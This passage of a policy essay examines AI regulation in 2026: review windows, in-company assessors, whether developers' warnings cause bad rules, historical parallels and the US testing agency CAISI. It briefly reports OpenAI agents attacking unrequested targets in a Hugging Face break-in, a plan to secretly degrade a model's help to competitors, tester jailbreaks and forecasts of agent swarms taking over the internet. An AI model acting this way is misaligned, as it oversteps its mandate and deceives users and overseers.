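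The short window also puts pressure on the testers. A company with a launch date, competitors and nervous investors will press for a quick answer, and the model it submits is almost ready to sell. If testers find a serious fault at that stage, adding a filter is much easier than retraining the model. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching record share sales would voluntarily put safety ahead of the sale price. The same question applies to their conduct during a voluntary review.

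Most of these faults are easy to fix without slowing the reviews. The government could publish its criteria, give written reasons and let an independent panel hear appeals within days. The pressure of the launch date is harder to remove, because it comes from reviewing models at release.

### Assessments inside the companies

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has proposed regular assessments inside the companies instead of a check before each release. In September, Amodei similarly called for evaluators who would work permanently inside each frontier company. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the idea.

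This approach fits how companies now use their models. They use new models for their own research and software long before customers see them, and a model can do damage during that time, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An assessor who visits regularly could see how a company trains its models, what its monitors catch and whether it fixed the faults from the last visit. Regular visits would also be easier to plan than a review of each launch. If six developers each released a covered model every two months, and each review took 30 days, officials would be reviewing three models at a time on average, and several launches in the same week could overwhelm them.

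Regular assessments also have weaknesses. Assessors who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, which is a common route to regulatory capture. A company could also train and deploy a much more capable model between two visits, so the schedule would need an exception for sudden jumps in ability. Finally, a release is a convenient time to refuse approval, but a problem found between releases may have no deadline.

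Assessors would therefore need to report to someone who could make the company act. The accord's board committees could partly fill this role from January, but the company's own directors sit on them, and the accord does not require the committees to tell the government or the public what they learn.

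## Do developers' warnings lead to bad rules?

After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, some software developers blamed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They thought he had been too vocal about the risks of his own technology, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), and one of them was using Anthropic's tools less, partly for that reason. Behind the complaint is a more general claim, that people who build a technology and call it dangerous frighten officials into making bad rules. It combines four narrower claims:

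1. Developers overstate the danger.
2. Officials believe them.
3. Officials act because of that belief.
4. The rules are worse as a result.

Some of these could be true and others false. In particular, an accurate warning can still lead to a bad rule.

### The charge of fear-mongering

David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

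In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Sacks explained how he thought the strategy worked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post. Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead, he wrote, that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He said they also wanted an approval process that would override product liability, and friendly evaluators who would police weaker competitors.

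Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives Sacks some support. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government help, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't, which is an ordinary reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

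The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a similar mixture of motives in 1983. Some American communities ban Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers like it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can satisfy both groups while repeating only the Baptists' reasons. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and his bootleggers were company heads who would profit from barriers to competition.

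Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings about danger, and that their safety policies also happen to be very good for business. When the company launched Fable, for example, it planned to make the model secretly less helpful to people developing competing language models. It said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and that it expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later agreed to tell users when this happened.

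Yandle's model works even if every Baptist is honest, so Amodei's sincerity does not refute it. A bootlegger's support also does not make a law bad. The model is more useful for predicting which provisions a company will back, since one that wants protection should favour those that burden its rivals and resist those that burden itself.

In March 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said the government would nationalize technology companies if they threatened white-collar jobs and also sued the military (Fortune, 2026). By September he thought the companies wanted this. He argued that a company whose product carries unlimited risks faces unlimited lawsuits, and that its only escape is to tell the government, "Nationalise us, please" (NDTV, *Nationalise Us, Please*).

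The September theory is weak. Karp said in the same interview that a company's value would collapse if it gave the government half the business, so nationalization would be a very expensive defence against lawsuits. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither Amodei nor Altman had mentioned nationalization. Karp also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Palantir sells the kind of software he recommends. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* reports that he told CNBC businesses could keep more control by combining open models with such software.

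In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, was too dangerous to release to the public. When officials treated its successors as dangerous in the June order, critics thought the company had no right to complain. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many such comments in the newsletter thezvi. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", although he also called the order "truly outrageous".

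### What Amodei had asked for

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had proposed something very different from the June order. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release, but only because of those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

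On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported government power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Lutnick's letter cited national security but didn't give details of the concern or set a test. Some people said Amodei had got his wish. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, replied that regulation is "a high-dimensional space" and that officials had "picked a very wrong point". He was right that a company can ask for one kind of rule without having to welcome every other kind.

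Amodei's requests also grew over time. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law would probably have missed them, so Anthropic settled on asking for disclosure. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. The essay still described transparency laws as the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei asked for binding tests in June and a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

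He has also said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Someone who only wanted to spread fear would probably have supported that pause. But supporting a slowdown only later also fits a company that became keener on strict rules as it overtook its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation than Sacks does but is also suspicious, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

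Silence would have had drawbacks too. Because Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do, it could work with US security agencies on who should get the model. Herrera and Nolan report that 12 American technology and financial companies received it first, followed by about 40 software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. If Anthropic had sold the model without comment, officials might have learned of its abilities from an attack, leaving them even less time to design a sensible response.

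### Whether the warnings were exaggerated

The first well-known test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. Amodei led OpenAI's research at the time, and Clark led its policy work. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August.

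In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. If the full model had been very dangerous, serious misuse should have followed, but none became known. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had therefore overestimated the immediate danger, though it had good reason to expect that later models would write more convincingly. The delay did little harm, and no government made a rule because of it.

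The warning about Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because Anthropic kept the model from the public and nobody knows what attackers would have done with it. The French technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. That supports Anthropic's claim that models had become very good at finding flaws, although the count includes flaws found with any company's models, many of them by defenders.

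VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of the flaws. That share of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled even though the share has hardly moved. Sceptics can reasonably say that the expected wave of attacks has not arrived, but attackers may yet use more of the recent flaws.

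Other companies had similar models. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, scored 71% on expert hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos scored 69%, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic was right about what its model could do, but withholding it could protect people only until competitors caught up.

A company with a product to sell also has reasons to play down danger. Anthropic's public defense of Fable in June was more reassuring than its own technical evidence. The company stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But Mowshowitz points out that, according to the document Anthropic published with the model, the British institute had found a substantial jailbreak and reported progress toward a universal one.

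Amodei's most alarming prediction will be easier to check. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this on the speed of recent progress and on the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in is evidence that agents can misbehave together, but it caused little economic damage. The prediction also depends on much more capable agents behaving just as badly, and developers may fix some of that behaviour first.

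### Whether officials believed them

Warnings affect public opinion. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. The experiments do not show how officials react, since officials also hear from lobbyists and intelligence agencies.

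When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for more oversight in September 2026, President Trump said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He also called the idea of robots taking over "a hoax", The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that an emergency attempt by Congress to regulate AI would hand the race to China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

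Trump and Sacks both distrusted the warnings, but they disagreed about what strict rules would do to the companies. Sacks thought the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Three months earlier, the same administration had taken Mythos's hacking abilities seriously enough to shut the model down. In September Trump cited the action against Anthropic as proof that the government already had the industry under control. Officials evidently found it much easier to believe a specific claim about hacking, which their own agencies could test, than a general claim about losing control of AI.

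### What set off the restrictions

The government could have issued an order even if Amodei had never published a warning. Amazon's report of a jailbreak was the immediate trigger for the June order, but the National Security Agency already wanted export controls, and some officials distrusted or disliked Anthropic. Later that month, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which the company wanted to put on general sale.

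Anthropic's warnings probably made the order more likely, but they probably weren't its main cause. A bypass sounds much worse in a product based on a model that its maker has called too dangerous to release, and Sacks used that description to justify the government's response.

The other cases do not reveal a regular pattern either.

| Case | Did insiders warn of danger first? | What followed | What best explains it |
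|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | State monopoly and strict secrecy | The bomb's power, the Army's existing control and a spy scandal |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Strict guidelines, which officials soon loosened | The scientists' own warning |
| Encryption, from 1977 | No, researchers opposed limits | Secrecy orders and export controls | The NSA's wish to read foreign messages |
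| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | No new rules | Little sign of harm |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | No | A four-week block | A data leak and existing privacy law |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Yes | Reporting duties, a vetoed bill and disclosure laws | The warnings, weakened by industry opposition |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Yes, about surveillance and autonomous weapons | Pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits | A contract dispute and anger at public criticism |
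| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Yes | A shutdown | Amazon's report, the NSA's concerns and distrust |
| Calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Yes | A voluntary accord | Recent hacks, and White House resistance to binding rules |

Insiders warned first in seven of these nine cases, and governments imposed strict limits on the technology in three of those seven. They also did so in the two cases without such a warning. Recombinant DNA is the only case where the developers' warning was clearly the main cause of strict rules.

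Nine hand-picked cases cannot show how often warnings lead to strict rules. Most of them are well known because a government did something dramatic, and a fair sample would include many warnings that officials ignored. The three cases from 2026 all involve Anthropic and the Trump administration, so they are not independent. Nobody can know what would have happened that June if Anthropic had described its models more quietly. The cases do rule out the claim that warnings reliably produce harsh rules.

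### Whether the warnings made rules worse

Research on industry influence mostly points to a different danger. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that companies would use their influence to prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favour some goals over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. The finding on agenda-setting partly supports Sacks, because a company that talks constantly about future catastrophes may draw officials away from other problems. But the study collected experts' opinions and did not measure the effect of any warning on any law.

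The companies' lobbying fits the experts' worry. While Altman was asking the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, OpenAI was trying to soften the European Union's AI Act. *Time* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI later opposed both of California's main bills on frontier models. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

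Anthropic is the main exception, and its proposals are a good test of Yandle's model. Its federal plan of June 2026 would apply only to developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. It would therefore burden Anthropic and its closest competitors and spare start-ups, the reverse of what a bootlegger would normally want. Sacks's suspicion about liability is harder to dismiss, but lawmakers could settle it by stating in any new law that passing a government test does not protect a company from lawsuits.

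Warnings may still make rules worse in a less deliberate way. The atomic scientists wanted the basic science to be open but got strict secrecy, the biologists at Asilomar got stricter guidelines than they had recommended, and Amodei asked for a process set out in law but received a letter. In all three cases, officials accepted that the technology was dangerous but did not adopt the remedy its developers had proposed. Officials are entitled to reject such proposals, since developers should not write their own rules. But they may also have found the danger much easier to grasp than the details of the remedy, especially when they were rushed.

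Developers can reduce this risk by explaining, when they give a warning, how officials could tell a serious failure from a minor one. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, but it published its scale for rating jailbreaks only after the government had shut Fable down and let it return.

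## Does technical knowledge make for better rules?

A scale for rating jailbreaks helps only if officials have the skill to apply it. But technical knowledge does not guarantee good rules, even though many people blame governments' poor handling of new technology on officials' lack of understanding, and the usual remedy is to hire more scientists. The National Security Agency (NSA) knew more about encryption than its critics did and still defended bad limits on it. Germany closed nearly half its nuclear reactors in 2011 under a chancellor who had trained as a physicist.

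### Understanding, law and testing

An official dealing with an alarming technology may need to know how it works, how a particular law would affect it, and whether a claim about it is true. People who know one of these things often don't know the others.

In 1946 many members of Congress did not understand how the atomic bomb worked. They talked as if it had a single "secret" to protect, and this misunderstanding helped produce a secrecy clause that is still in force.

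California's legislators had debated frontier models for almost two years when they passed SB 53, but they misjudged the effect of its wording. The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

When President Carter ordered the relocation at Love Canal in 1980, the government lacked the test results it needed. The Environmental Protection Agency did not publish the results of that year's sampling until 1982. They showed contamination at the canal and in the homes right next to it, but no clear evidence that it had spread to the wider emergency area.

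Hiring scientists mainly helps prevent the kind of mistake Congress made in 1946. Preventing the other two kinds requires lawyers who know the technology, and testers who have staff, equipment and access before an emergency starts.

### How legislators respond to information

The most direct evidence on lawmakers and AI comes from an experiment by two political scientists at Purdue University. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet, and a control version gave only basic background on the think tank.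 The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones.

Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether they registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by about as much. The choice between economic and ethical themes made no difference. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than others.

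This experiment measured attention, which may not lead to good laws. A legislator who clicked may have read two lines and learned nothing. The experiment also does not show that legislators prefer anecdotes to facts, since a true story about a wrongful arrest contains facts. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five similar trials on substance use, which have the same limitation and involved only politicians already active on the issue.

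Adam Zelizer got closer to real decisions by preparing briefings on 16 bills that were before a Southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus for a couple of years (Niskanen Center, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*). He briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of the bills, chosen at random, and used the other 12 as a comparison. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), he concludes that briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion all help legislators take positions.

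If legislators learn from each other, a legislature may need only a few members who know a subject well. Rutgers (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training often champion evidence-based policies and that their colleagues trust them on science. But a briefing can win votes for a bad bill if the person giving it is wrong or has an interest in the result.

Surveys of what officials know about AI are much weaker evidence. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they invited. Ninety-six per cent supported the "careful management" of AI, which hardly anyone would oppose, and 65% preferred to start regulating at once rather than wait. The legislators who responded probably knew and cared more about AI than those who didn't, so their answers may not represent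 legislators in general.

In the survey, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own knowledge of AI. But both parties ranked academics second among the people they would consult on AI's ethical and social effects.

Two Colorado bills suggest that academics can sometimes help a bill win support from both parties. No academic testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. But the bills also faced different levels of opposition, with ten insurance associations fighting the first and only two witnesses opposing the second. Support from both parties also doesn't show that a bill is well written.

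### The advisers Congress gave up

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. It published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to computer security.

One of the Office of Technology Assessment's best-known papers, written by the physicist Ashton Carter in 1984, examined President Reagan's hope of a shield against Soviet missiles. Carter judged a near-perfect defence too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused. Congress kept funding the missile defence programme, although it usually gave Reagan less than he requested.

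A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies often arrived too late to affect a vote, and some conservatives thought them biased. Congress's audit agency has since taken over part of the work.

*Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) argues that federal agencies' influence on Congress's agenda depends on how their capacity compares with that of congressional committees. If that is right, closing the office made Congress more dependent on the agencies it is supposed to supervise. Nobody can show that American technology laws would have been better if the office had stayed open, and the missile paper suggests that good advice would sometimes have made only a modest difference.

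### Government testers without authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, does for the executive branch some of what the old office did for Congress. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But neither the companies nor other officials have to follow its advice.

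Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before a June 2026 government order forced it offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. More senior officials made that decision, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* cites sources who said Lutnick had once lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. The government largely left CAISI's specialists out of the decision to start the shutdown, but then relied on them to help decide when to end it.

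CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger and more stable.

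| | CAISI, United States | AI Security Institute, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About £66 million, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times CAISI's number |
| Leadership in November 2026 | An acting director | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
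| Publication of test results | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues |
| Power to block a model | None | None |

CAISI gets only about half of one per cent of NIST's total appropriation, which *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts at $1.85 billion. The British figures come from Mint's *AI oversight* and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The British institute has used its resources to gain influence. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But a company could still release a model in which the institute had found a serious fault. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether such a body is still fit for purpose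 as calls for regulation grow.

American legislators have tried to strengthen CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to put it into law. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, far less than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks it needs. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

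More money won't solve every problem, because the science of testing is also behind. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might have helped in June, when decision-makers paid CAISI little attention, but it would also make it easier for political staff to influence CAISI's findings. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had followed the evidence. Office of Senator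 Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the lack of publication with the White House.

### Angela Merkel and Germany's reactors

If technical knowledge protects a government from overreaction, it should have protected Germany's after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had worked as a researcher before entering politics. In the 1990s she was the minister responsible for reactor safety.

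An earlier German government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to close all the country's reactors by about 2022. Merkel's coalition extended their lives in 2010, in some cases into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests over the following weeks, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Within days of the disaster Merkel suspended the extensions, and eight of the 17 reactors went offline for safety checks. By the end of May her government decided to close those eight for good and the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

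The first step was sensible, because it gave engineers time to look for similar weaknesses. The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in mid-May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures, although none met its highest standard for withstanding a plane crash. A second panel, which included clergy and social scientists, treated the question as an ethical one and recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The government tested the plants, as a careful regulator should, but the results did not determine its decision.

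Public pressure explains the speed of Merkel's reversal on nuclear power much better than any new discovery about reactors. She told parliament that Fukushima had changed her mind because even a country as technologically advanced as Japan could not fully control the risk. That was a reasonable lesson, but German engineers had always known that reactors carried some risk, and they learned little from the tsunami about plants on German rivers. Her party also faced an election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

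Her government also misjudged the law. Courts later ruled that the temporary shutdown of the Biblis plant was unlawful because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

### What the German closures cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers then estimated the effects on prices, carbon emissions and air pollution.

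Their 2020 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that $8.7 billion of this came from air pollution deaths. Dividing that by 1,100 deaths gives about $7.9 million per death, so the result depends heavily on the value the researchers put on a life. In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

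A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, a figure invented for illustration. The closures would have to prevent one such accident every 60 to 170 years to justify their cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and there had been two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, the ten German reactors closed by 2017 would have had one about every 700 years.

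The strongest objection is that some of these reactors would have closed anyway without the 2010 extension, since Merkel mostly restored a plan that an elected government had already negotiated. Germany could also have avoided many of the deaths, which came from burning coal, by closing coal plants faster. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the result holds even after allowing for the investment in wind and solar power that defenders say the phase-out encouraged. The study cannot show how much extra a society should pay to avoid a rare catastrophe and the burden of storing nuclear waste.

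*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, puts the toll at 24,000 early deaths. Over fifteen years that would be about 1,600 a year, almost 50% more than in the working paper.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a specific death from air pollution to a specific power station. This is the availability heuristic that Kuran and Sunstein described. Some supporters may also have understood the figures and still preferred to live without reactors, which is a choice about values that technical knowledge can't settle.

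### Japan's shutdown and cold weather

Japan also stopped its nuclear power stations after the accident and burned more fossil fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that electricity then became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with those from the accident. They cited an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their results held for the whole country, higher prices would probably have killed more people than the accident within four years.

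The comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown's harm should be compared with that of the future accidents it might have prevented, since closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Regulators also needed some time to check other plants for the same weakness, and the government could have prevented some of the winter deaths by subsidizing heating. The study is stronger evidence against keeping safe reactors closed for years than against the first inspections.

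About nine-tenths of the accident deaths in the comparison came from the evacuation, itself an emergency response. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but officials had to weigh radiation against the danger of moving frail people from hospitals and care homes. They could not have learned how to do that by studying how a reactor works.

### Ignorance and other causes of bad rules

Ignorance is only one possible reason for a bad response. Officials may also act too fast, give in to public pressure, pursue their own agency's aims or lack a suitable law.

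| Response | Probable main cause of the fault | Would more technical knowledge have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy, 1946 | A spy scandal and a mistaken belief in a single secret | Somewhat, though a physicist was already advising the Senate committee |
| 40-bit encryption limit, 1992 | The NSA's wish to read foreign messages | Very little |
| German reactor closures, 2011 | Public pressure | Very little |
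| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Haste | A little |
| The gap in SB 53, 2025 | A failure to imagine harm without injuries | Yes |
| Order against Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Distrust, haste and an unsuitable law | Yes, if officials had waited for more tests |

These judgments are debatable, and the causes overlap. Haste, for example, does more damage when officials know little, because they have no time to learn. But ignorance alone does not explain most of these cases. The NSA case shows this most clearly, since the agency's skill made it better at pursuing an aim that was too narrow. The law can also limit what knowledgeable officials can do. In 1937, officials knew exactly what the poison was but had to rely on a misbranding charge.

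### Experts who are too close to the industry

A government that hires AI experts will usually have to hire them from AI companies. Christiano came from OpenAI and Burns from Anthropic. Few people have tested a frontier model without working for a company that builds one or needing its permission. Experts hired from these companies may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to a better-paid job. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, told Axios that sport separates "the referee from the team players" and that regulation should never come from industry.

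Keeping out everyone with industry experience would leave very few people able to do the tests. Waiting periods and limits on owning shares can reduce the conflict of interest, and publishing reasons lets others check the work. The White House's removal of Burns is a warning that officials can also use suspicion of bias to get rid of an expert for political reasons.

People without technical training have sometimes judged well. The residents on Cambridge's review board of 1976 reached a sound decision on recombinant DNA, but they had about four months, a narrow question and experts from both sides to examine. They also started from federal guidelines that scientists had written. A minister with 90 minutes and one company's report has none of these advantages.

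### What experts can and cannot change

Technical knowledge seems to affect the details of a rule more than the decision to have one. Biologists could not stop Cambridge from debating their research, but federal officials used evidence about weakened bacteria to identify which experiments they could safely exempt from the strictest rules. Similarly, in June 2026 government specialists could tell Anthropic which repairs were still inadequate. A government with such specialists can correct a mistake faster.

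Technical knowledge has much less effect on what officials want or how much risk the public will accept, and it has no effect if the people making the decision don't ask for it. CAISI had already examined Anthropic's model when Lutnick signed his letter, but no law required him to consult CAISI. Congress could require officials to get a written assessment from government testers before ordering a shutdown, or within a few days of the order in an emergency, and to publish as much of the assessment as security allows.
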